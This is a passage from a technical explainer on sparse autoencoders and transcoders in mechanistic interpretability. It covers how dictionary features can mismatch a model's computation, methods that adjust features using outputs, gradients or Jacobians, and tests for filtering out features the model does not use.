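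These dictionaries make general features easier to find, but they learn their levels from activations. They may group fruits together because of how people write about fruit, even if the model's later layers treat apples and bananas separately. Before merging "apple" and "banana" into one node of a circuit, a researcher still needs to know what those layers do with them.

### Coloured shapes

Chughtai and Bushnaq give an example in which the sparsity penalty leads to the wrong features. A network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. If the four dimensions of the activation stand for red, blue, square and circle, a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a red circle is (1, 0, 0, 1).

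An SAE with four features could learn either the two colours and two shapes or their four combinations. Either set rebuilds every activation exactly. With colours and shapes as features, L0 is 2 and the strengths add up to 2. With combinations, L0 is 1 and the single strength is 1.41. The combinations therefore have the lower penalty, and so the lower loss, at any positive λ, even though the network uses colour and shape.

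The count changes if several colours and shapes are active at once. With k of each, the factored dictionary has 2k active features and the dictionary of combinations has k², assuming that a combination is active whenever both its parts are. The numbers are equal at k = 2. At k = 3 they are 6 and 9, so the factored dictionary is sparser. Chughtai and Bushnaq used such a case, with nine possible features of each kind, to clarify that they were not claiming SAEs always learn combinations.

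This reversal depends on measuring sparsity by L0. With the L1 penalty, each of the nine combinations at k = 3 needs a strength of 0.47, for a total of 4.24, whereas the six separate features add up to 6. If the number of active features is always the same, the combinations have the lower L1 penalty at every k. But they need a dictionary of 81 features instead of 18, so a small SAE may not have room for them.

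One way to recover the parts is to train a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the feature directions of another SAE. For example, it could rebuild the directions for nine colour-shape combinations from six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. The meta-SAE has to be smaller than the original dictionary, because with nine features it could copy the nine directions with an L0 of 1. The parts that meta-SAEs find are often interpretable, but because meta-SAEs are trained only on the first SAE's directions, they add no information about how the network uses those directions.

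Merging by hand seems easier here, by adding the strengths of "red square" and "red circle" to get "red". This works for a later neuron that responds to red, because both features give it the same input. It fails for a neuron that responds only to red squares, because the merged "red" node would wrongly predict the same response to a red circle.

Both kinds of neuron can read the same activations. Suppose network A has four later neurons, one for each colour and shape, while network B has one for each combination. The neuron for red squares in B could be

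ReLU(red + square − 1)

which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. If the features are colours and shapes, the graph of network A needs four links and that of B needs eight, because each of B's neurons depends on a colour and a shape. If the features are combinations, A needs eight links and B needs four. By Chughtai and Bushnaq's standard of the simplest causal graph, the right features are therefore colours and shapes in A and combinations in B. But the activations are identical, and so is any SAE trained on them.

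One commenter on their post thought this mismatch mattered less, because a researcher may still be able to piece together the model's own features from the later computation, even if an SAE divides things up differently. The authors replied that the same defence would work for the raw neurons. Those represent the activations perfectly, and a researcher could in principle work out the right features from them by studying the later layers. But a decomposition is supposed to find those features itself. If finding them takes information about later computation, then activations alone were not enough.

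The authors answered that the same defence would work for the raw neurons. The neurons represent the activations perfectly, and a researcher could in principle work out the right features from them by studying the later layers. But finding those features is the whole purpose of a decomposition. If finding them requires information about later computation, then activations alone were not enough.

The commenter is right about network A as long as every red thing is a square or a circle. But if a red triangle has the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), network A's neuron for red responds as usual, while SAE features that require both a colour and a shape stay off. The merged "red" node then has a strength of zero. "Red square" plus "red circle" may be a good translation of "red" for a fixed set of familiar prompts, but it doesn't reliably predict what the network will do with new inputs.

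## Adjusting features to fit the computation

Merging leaves the features unchanged, so it could not make the "red" node respond to a red triangle. Adjustment changes a feature's direction, or the boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't, so that the feature matches what later layers use. This requires information from outside the layer's activations, such as the model's output, gradients or weights.

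### A curve divided in two ways

Chughtai and Bushnaq describe activations that lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. GPT-2 small has such a curve at its input, where a vector encodes each token's position in the text, and SAEs trained there learn features for short segments of it. An SAE with 500 features might divide the curve into 500 segments. The model itself may approximate the curve with only 100 sparse features, which are coarser than the SAE's along most of the curve but finer in a few segments that matter to the computation.

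Suppose the curve is 1,000 units long and each SAE feature covers 2 units. The model uses 50 features of 19 units each for the first 950 units, and 50 features of 1 unit each for the rest. Merging the first nine SAE features gives a node for units 0 to 18, but the model's first feature ends at 19, in the middle of the next SAE feature. Near the end of the curve, each SAE feature covers two of the model's features, and merging cannot separate them, so the SAE features' boundaries have to move. The SAE's own loss does not favor moving them, because one feature is active at a time in either dictionary and the 500 SAE segments fit the curve more closely overall.

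### One direction out of ten

Chughtai and Bushnaq also consider an MLP layer in which ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². Three neurons are enough to show the problem. For x between 0 and 3, let

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(x − 1), a₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

output = a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃

At x = 2 the activation is (2, 1, 0) and the output is 4. At x = 3 the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 9. Between whole numbers the output is slightly too high, for example 2.5 instead of 2.25 at x = 1.5.

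The output depends only on the activation's dot product with (1, 2, 2). Replacing (2, 1, 0) with (4, 0, 0) keeps the dot product at 4, but the replacement would have a squared error of 5 in an SAE's loss. The direction (1, 2, 2) also doesn't stand out in the activations. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the activations vary most along roughly (0.77, 0.59, 0.22), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.80 to (1, 2, 2). With ten neurons, nine of the ten dimensions have no effect on the output.

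In this small network, the output weights show the right direction, but finding it is much harder when a layer computes many functions in superposition. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, and write the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average. Every function has its own ten-dimensional region of activation space, these regions overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. An SAE trained on the neurons would find several directions per function. These would be active on roughly the right inputs and might look interpretable, but their connections to the next layer would be complicated.

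Decomposing the layer's output instead of its neurons avoids the unread directions, since those directions never reach the output. A transcoder does this, but each of its features is a ReLU of a linear function, like the neurons above, so it still needs several features to build x². Bushnaq expected that ordinary transcoders would struggle for this reason but would probably manage. The features would at least share an output direction, which would make them easy to merge.

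### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the model's output instead of the layer's activations. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones y:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

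The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. The model's weights stay fixed. A reconstruction error now adds nothing to the loss if it has no effect on the output.

This kind of loss solves the small x² example, if we treat 4 as the model's output. A feature along (1, 0, 0) needs a strength of 4 to produce that output. A feature along (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the important direction scaled to length 1, needs a strength of only 4/3, the least of any direction. The sparsity penalty is therefore lowest for the direction that the output depends on.

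In a deep network, a reconstruction might produce the right output by a different route through the later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version that adds the squared differences between the original and the new activations at all later layers. They compared three SAEs for the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 features at the start of training, that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

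| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both new versions raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. More training data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably help the ordinary SAE. Much of what the ordinary SAE captures therefore seems to matter little for the output. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

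The version trained on the output alone did compute that output differently. Its activations at later layers were much further from the original ones, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different features. The version that also matched later activations learned similar features across seeds, so it is the better candidate for finding the model's own features.

The SAE that matched later activations also represented far less of a direction much like the unread ones in the x² example. This is the direction along which activations vary most before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from it, compared with only 2 in the SAE that matched later activations. Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along this direction with one from another text, at every position except the first. The output changed by a KL divergence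 of only 0.01, less than when they did the same for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variation.

End-to-end training can refine SAE features that are too coarse for the curve, because they make the output worse, but the loss doesn't directly penalise features that are too fine. If the model treats ten segments of the curve alike, the loss is the same whether the dictionary has one feature for them or ten, since only one is active at a time. Only the dictionary's limited size favours the single feature. In practice, though, features split less with end-to-end training. The ordinary SAE had separate features for "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while comparable features in the SAE trained to match later activations responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

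### Correcting an ordinary SAE

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. Karvonen trained SAEs on activations as usual and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, to

½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL )

with α set for each batch so that the two terms were equal. This removed between 20% and 50% of the increase in the model's loss. In Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time. It did worse with only 20 active features.

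A rank-2 correction, which can move the features only within the same two dimensions, achieved more than half of the improvement. A small linear correction after the SAE achieved about 60%, but added almost nothing to an SAE that Karvonen had already fine-tuned. Much of the error therefore seems to be simple and shared by many features. This is encouraging for anyone starting from an ordinary SAE, but such a simple correction is unlikely to redraw hundreds of boundaries on a curve.

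Researchers can also adjust the model instead of the features. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains low-rank updates to the language model. This also lowers the loss, but the features then describe a slightly different model from the one the researchers set out to understand.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, changed how a TopK SAE selects its active features. An ordinary TopK SAE selects the strongest features, even if they have little effect on the output. For example, it ranks a feature with a strength of 5 that changes the output by 0.1 per unit above one with a strength of 1 that changes it by 2 per unit, although the second has four times the effect. Olmo and colleagues also use gradients in the selection, and report that their reconstructions preserve the model's performance better at the same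 sparsity. Using gradients moves the boundaries of features towards inputs on which they matter, but it still doesn't penalise extra segments on a curve.

### Dictionaries of attributions

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed building gradients into the loss itself. The reasoning was that a feature is a representation of the input but also an action on the output, and both should be sparse. Let g be the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation x. The attribution of feature i is its strength times the effect of its direction, fᵢ (dᵢ · g), and the full loss is

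‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ + α Σ |fᵢ (dᵢ · g)| + β |(x − x̂) · g|

The third term penalises attributions, and the fourth penalises errors that matter to the model's loss.

In the x² example, with the output in place of the model's loss, g is (1, 2, 2). Replacing (2, 1, 0) with (4, 0, 0) adds nothing to the fourth term. But the third term is no lower for a feature along the important direction than for the neurons. With the neurons as features, the attributions at x = 2 are 2 × 1 and 1 × 2, which add up to 4. A single feature along (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) has a strength of 4/3 and an effect of 3 per unit, which also gives 4. The attributions always add up to the effect of the whole reconstruction (leaving aside its constant offset), so this penalty discourages features whose effects cancel, but not features that share an effect. Discouraging shared effects would require a penalty closer to counting features.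 And because the first term still penalises reconstruction errors, the dictionary would still represent the nine unread dimensions. The curve also remains a problem, since a feature for a segment has no attribution on inputs where it is inactive.

Anthropic briefly tried the loss on a one-layer transformer. The resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider this decisive. In the discussion of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post, a researcher who had used a similar penalty in another project called it brittle and painful to train.

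### Sparse Jacobians

Attributions measure a feature's effect on the final loss. A circuit also needs simple links between features, and Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained for these directly. They place one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and train the two together with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the layer's input and output, k is the number of active features in each SAE, and Jᵢⱼ is the change in later feature i per unit of earlier feature j.

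Suppose the activation is (u, v), and one later feature equals u and another equals v. If the earlier features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both later features depend on both earlier ones, and the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries add up to 2.8. Changing the directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves two nonzero entries, each equal to 1, for a total of 2. Both pairs of directions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so only the Jacobian term favors the second pair.

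With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only k features are active on each side, so with k = 32 only 1,024 entries matter. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that avoids a separate backward pass for each active feature. Training a pair of these SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

The method made the Jacobian much sparser in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, while the reconstructions got only slightly worse and the features stayed about as interpretable. As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with random weights, whose Jacobians were considerably less sparse. This is good evidence that the method captures some structure learned in training. With ordinary SAEs, the difference between trained and random models was relatively small, so features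 learned from activations alone seem to fit the computation only a little better than chance.

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also lowered earlier features' strengths by 1 (the median strength was 2.5). In 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the later feature. However, the Jacobian includes only features that are already active, so it leaves out those that the change activates. Li found such activations to be common in TopK SAEs.

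A pair of Jacobian SAEs could represent x² as a single link from a feature for x to a feature for x², because the circuit leaves out the neurons in between. The link's strength would depend on x, because the slope of x² does. The method helps less with the curve. A later feature that reads ten segments of the curve has ten possible inputs, but only one is active at a time, so for any given model input the Jacobian looks as sparse as it would with a single feature.

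### Sparsely connected transcoders

In 2025 Jacob Drori tried a stricter form of sparsity, in which two features are connected either on every input or on none. On the curve, a later feature that reads units 0 to 19 would need links to ten of the SAE's 2-unit features, but to only one feature if the features followed the model's boundaries. A penalty on the number of links therefore favours the model's boundaries, unlike the per-input penalties.

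Drori trained CLTs for the MLP layers and SAEs for the attention layers. Each virtual weight has a learned mask that is either 1 or 0, and the replacement model runs twice in each training step. In the ordinary run, each CLT and SAE takes the original model's activations as input. In the sparsely connected run, a feature receives input only from the activations at the model's input and from earlier features that the masks connect to it, and attention patterns come from the original model. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of both runs, the disagreement between them and the number of open connections. Drori included the ordinary run partly because the sparsely connected run alone could learn to reproduce the activations by a different mechanism from the original model's.

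In Pythia-70M, the errors fell as the number of connections rose, and many features and connections were interpretable. But one feature, active on capitalised words after "of", had 169 connections in a run where the median was about 100. Many features also stopped being active on any text, as also happened in ordinary dictionaries trained with the same code. Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than looking at the largest virtual weights between standard SAEs.

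The dictionaries also continued to split features. A later feature might connect to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many more, where one "animal" feature would have been enough. The penalty on links did not solve this problem, which is another form of the curve problem. Drori cites Bushnaq's argument that the difficulty may be fundamental, because a model can use both "animal" and "elephant" in different computations, and a dictionary that makes both active at once counts part of the same vector twice. Like ordinary transcoders, sparsely connected ones need several features to approximate x².

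### Starting from the neurons

The features a dictionary ends up with also depend on where training starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features before and after training in TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Features that came to match a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many had barely moved. In a JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most active features turned far from their starting directions.

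They then initialized the encoder with the neurons' own input directions, plus 10% noise. After training, 92% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's input direction, compared with 11% from a random start, and training reached the same loss faster. The 92% figure partly reflects the starting point, so it is not strong evidence that the model uses all these features. But the comparison shows that very different dictionaries can fit a layer's output about equally well, and that minimizing the loss alone won't give a feature the right direction.

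A useful feature can combine several neurons, even when the search for features starts from single neurons. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons in layer 22 that each responded to other things too. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. A dictionary for the x² layer would have to combine neurons in a similar way.

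### A transcoder that memorises

Even a transcoder of the right form can miss a layer's true directions. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiments, the transcoder did better than the SAE, but its directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 to the true ones.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can go further wrong and learn a mechanism the layer doesn't have. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, with two neurons per number:

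yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most of the numbers are zero on any one input, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The layer stayed the same, and it treats p like any other input. But the transcoder learned an additional feature that was active on p and wrote p to the output. A feature like this could have the strength

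ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which is 1 on p and 0 on any input with only one of the three numbers.

The reason is the sparsity penalty. The correct solution has three active features on p, each with strength 1 and an output direction of length 1. With the tanh penalty and c = 1, their total penalty is 3 × tanh 1, or about 2.28 in units of λ. The memorised feature replaces all three with one output direction of length √3, so its penalty is tanh √3, or about 0.94. To get this lower penalty, the three ordinary features have to turn so that they are off on p, which causes errors on other inputs. Memorising p therefore lowers the total loss only if p is common enough or the penalty strong enough. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

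### Matching the derivatives

The memorised feature gives the right output on p, but the wrong derivatives. If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer's second output falls to 0.9 and the other two stay at 1. The memorised feature lowers all three to 0.9. For the first three inputs and outputs, the two Jacobians are

real layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

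They differ by 1 in six places, so the squared differences add up to 6. Jacobian matching adds this sum to the training loss, which can outweigh the reduction in loss from memorising p.

Calculating whole Jacobians for a large layer would take far too much computation. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results. In the example, the difference between the Jacobians has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. Each number in v is randomly 1 or −1. If all three have the same sign, which happens in two of the eight cases, the squared difference between the results is 12. In the other six cases it is 4. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6, the same as the sum of the squared entries in the full difference. Training can therefore use one random comparison at a time.

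With this term in the loss, the memorised feature disappeared from Olah's toy model, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. The term might also help with the curve, because an MLP layer's derivatives change where its neurons switch on or off, and a transcoder with boundaries elsewhere would have the wrong derivatives near them. For x², the term would push the transcoder towards the slopes of the three neurons, so it would keep three features rather than find one. Olah tested neither case.

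A transcoder can also match derivatives without learning the right mechanism. A feature whose strength is ReLU(100x − 99.99) reaches only 0.01 at x = 1, so it adds almost nothing to an L1 penalty, but its derivative is 100. Olah observed this problem and found that the tanh penalty lessened it.

Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable if the model uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. Singular values of the layer's Jacobian measure how strongly the output responds to changes in perpendicular directions. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large singular value that belongs to the feature, and nine small ones that exist only because the neurons are shared. A transcoder that reproduced the small ones would be modelling interference. Olah therefore recommends pushing towards a better match without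 expecting a perfect one. This makes the score of 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B hard to judge, since nobody knows what a good transcoder should score.

### Is adjustment a concession?

All these methods use information about the computation that is missing from a layer's activations. As with the coloured shapes, Bushnaq sees this as an admission that activations alone are not enough. Bushnaq was also sceptical that end-to-end SAEs, transcoders or attribution dictionaries were enough in their current form.

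The commenter who had defended SAEs replied that correcting them for their effects on the output might mean adjusting the dictionary while keeping most of its value. On this view, the value lies in a list of concepts that people can understand. Someone who knows that a model represents "red" and "square", but not whether it combines them, already knows far more than someone looking at raw neurons. (The same commenter often doubted that SAE features were in fact interpretable enough for this.)

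How much a bad first draft matters depends on the flaw. Olah distinguishes unfaithful mechanisms from correct but needlessly complicated ones, and sees the complication mainly as extra work for anyone trying to understand them. Splitting the curve into 500 pieces mostly creates this extra work, since a researcher has to study more features than necessary but can still describe the activations correctly. The memorised data point is more serious because it gives a false description of the layer.

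Some evidence suggests that features found layer by layer are a good starting point. Anthropic rescaled SAE features in a four-layer transformer and compared the damage with that from other changes of similar size. The preliminary results suggested that the model is unusually sensitive to feature directions. Braun and colleagues found that many features of their more stable end-to-end SAE resembled those of ordinary SAEs, though another group of features did not. They suggested starting from ordinary SAEs to save training time.

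Karvonen's results make it harder to say what adjustment has achieved. SAEs trained end to end from the start reached a similar loss to fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including tests of feature absorption and of how cleanly features separate related facts. The two methods may have found quite different features that preserve the output about equally well. The fine-tuned features are easier to work with, but Karvonen points out that the end-to-end features could be closer to the model's own computation and just harder to interpret. Neither the model's loss nor the SAEBench scores can show whether they are closer.

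## Filtering out features the model does not use

Adjusting a feature makes sense only if the model uses something close to it. Some features correspond to nothing in the model's later computation, and the remedy is to delete them. They are hard to find because they may be easy to interpret and may help reconstruct the activations.

Suppose a small model receives two numbers, x and y. One neuron reads x, another reads y, and the output is

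ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(y − 1).

In all the data, the points (x, y) lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as independent and would handle a point off the curve in the same way. An SAE trained on these points may learn one feature for each short piece of the curve. At the point (3, 4), a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activation with a strength of 5. Separate features for x and y would need strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. Both reconstructions are exact, so the sparsity penalty favours the feature for the piece of curve. That feature captures a real regularity in the data, but one that the model doesn't use, which makes it a dataset feature. (The curve in the previous section was different, because there the model did divide the curve into segments, just not the same ones as the SAE.)

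Training on a layer's computation doesn't necessarily prevent this. If an MLP layer only rotates the plane, a transcoder can still learn a separate feature for each piece of the curve. Each feature detects its piece in the layer's input and writes the rotated piece to the output.

### Unused and unwanted features

People also filter out features that the model uses but its users don't want it to use. Marks and colleagues introduced a method for this called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations with this set, then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors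 and nurses.

They first found the circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's predictions by estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero. They inspected the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They needed no extra labels. The table gives accuracies on the balanced set in percent. A classifier that ignores gender should be right about gender only 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

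| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without the 55 neurons that most affect gender accuracy | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

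SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender accuracy, even though that measurement used the balanced set's labels. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons (again counting output coordinates as neurons) because they could interpret almost none of them. The experiment was easy in one respect, because the researchers knew to look for gender.

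SHIFT is good evidence that SAE features are useful for editing a model, but it provides little evidence about dataset features. The 55 features were in the circuit because they affected the classifier, so deleting them changes the model. A description of the original classifier has to include the gender features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Training SAEs on a network that has learned nothing can show how much of a dictionary could come from the data alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the models as they were before training, as well as trained models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything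 else. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. The random networks' SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well as the trained network's, measured by explained variance (the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures) and cosine similarity.

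The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 for a feature active on only one token and ln 4, or about 1.39, for one equally active on four. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise. The SAEs trained on the random models had mostly found features for single tokens, which are easy to explain.

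We should expect a random network to preserve such features. If its input is a sparse sum of directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, multiplying by any matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …, which is a sparse sum of new directions with the same strengths. An SAE can find these directions even though W is random. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that a random MLP may make its inputs look sparser than they were, though they didn't settle which effect matters more in transformers. They note that earlier work on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their explanation is that important concepts in language tend to be rare, so a method that looks for sparse structure will find meaningful features, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

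These results mean that a good explanation score is not evidence that the model uses a feature. They don't measure what share of a trained model's features are dataset features, and Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. A trained model may also use some of the simple features already present in a random one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. One baseline kept the features' output directions fixed at random values during training. A second let them move, provided their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's directions, so training could change only the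 thresholds and the output directions.

The second baseline came close to ordinary SAEs, with an average explanation score of 0.87 compared with 0.90, and explained variance of 0.79 compared with 0.85. Even with completely fixed output directions, the best single feature for detecting a concept such as a text's topic or language had an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as in the ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

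The restriction in the second baseline is weaker than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. A feature that has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start can still reach about 0.6 with the model's direction. With the output directions completely fixed, explained variance dropped to 0.58, so the ordinary SAEs had learned something in training. But the usual scores are a poor measure of whether they had learned features the model uses.

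### Features that come back in every run

A better test for telling trained networks from random ones is whether the same features return when the SAE is retrained from different random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply, although the features could still get high explanation scores.

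Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of descriptions of stable features.

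One could filter features by stability and discard those that do not reappear across runs. In a version of this, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench.

But an unstable feature may lie in a part of the activation space that the model does use. Together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same subspace as those from another, so the SAEs may just have represented it with different axes. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data that had 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of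 the time. Later layers could still use particular directions in such a plane, and deleting all the unstable features would hide this.

Stability doesn't prove that a model uses a feature either. A regularity in the data is the same in every run, so an SAE could repeatedly learn the pieces of a curve that the model doesn't use. This is less of a worry given that the data alone produced few stable features in the random GPT-2. However, a random network may scramble regularities that a trained one preserves but doesn't use.

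Changing an SAE's training data is a direct way to look for such features. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs learn spurious features from text that the model doesn't handle well. They had each model generate text from only the marker that opens a document, then trained SAEs on that text. In Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs trained this way from different starting weights shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on three sets of instructions and answers. In Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction sets led to just as much overlap as the model's own text. Ordinary web text led to more overlap than the model's own text in four of five models, so the results support the suspicion only for rather unusual data.

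They also counted "fake features", defined as features active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake features than SAEs trained on web text. This check is useful for finding features that are active on almost anything, but it would probably miss a feature for one piece of an unused curve, since few random inputs would fall on that piece.

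### Deleting one feature at a time

The most direct filter is ablation: deleting a feature while the model runs and seeing whether anything changes. If a feature has strength f and direction d, the researcher subtracts fd from the activation and runs the later layers on the result. Steering is a similar test that raises, lowers or reverses the feature's strength.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features for single words, a kind also common in random networks. They measured how much deleting each feature changed the logit of its word (the score from which the model calculates the word's probability), and compared this with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength in the same SAE. Deleting the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of the 208 layers tested, which spanned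 seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs.

Part of this difference could be automatic, because a feature that points along a word's embedding may raise that word's logit just by being present. But the difference remained in eight of nine layers in a comparison with other features equally well aligned with an embedding. So a feature can be simple enough to appear in a random network and still matter in a trained one.

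Most of the effects were small. Deleting a feature for a number changed that number's logit by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns. Whether the noun features count as used therefore depends on the threshold. Where the effect is measured also matters, because deletions in late layers had larger effects on the output, while those in early layers disrupted more of the layers between the deletion and the output.

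It also matters which SAE the feature comes from. With the public Llama Scope SAEs, other features in the same layer usually made up for the deleted one. In 96% to 98% of cases, a direct reading of that layer's activation still ranked the word no lower than twice its earlier rank. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. Differences between the Llama and Gemma models could account for much of this gap. But Cho and colleagues also compared two types of SAE within the same Gemma models, and deleting a feature for the same word damaged later layers more with one type than with the other.

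Redundancy of this kind makes it risky to filter features one by one. Suppose a behaviour occurs when the total strength of two features is at least 1, and each has a strength of 1. Deleting either one leaves a total of 1, so the behaviour still occurs and both features look unused. A researcher who then deletes both will stop the behaviour.

Many methods filter features by their estimated effect instead of deleting them individually. Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs keep only nodes whose estimated effect on the output is large enough, and Olmo and colleagues build such estimates into the SAE's choice of active features. Filtering this way takes much less compute and removes features irrelevant to the behaviour under study. But a feature with no effect on one set of prompts may still matter on another, so this kind of filter can't identify dataset features by itself.

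### Downstream connections

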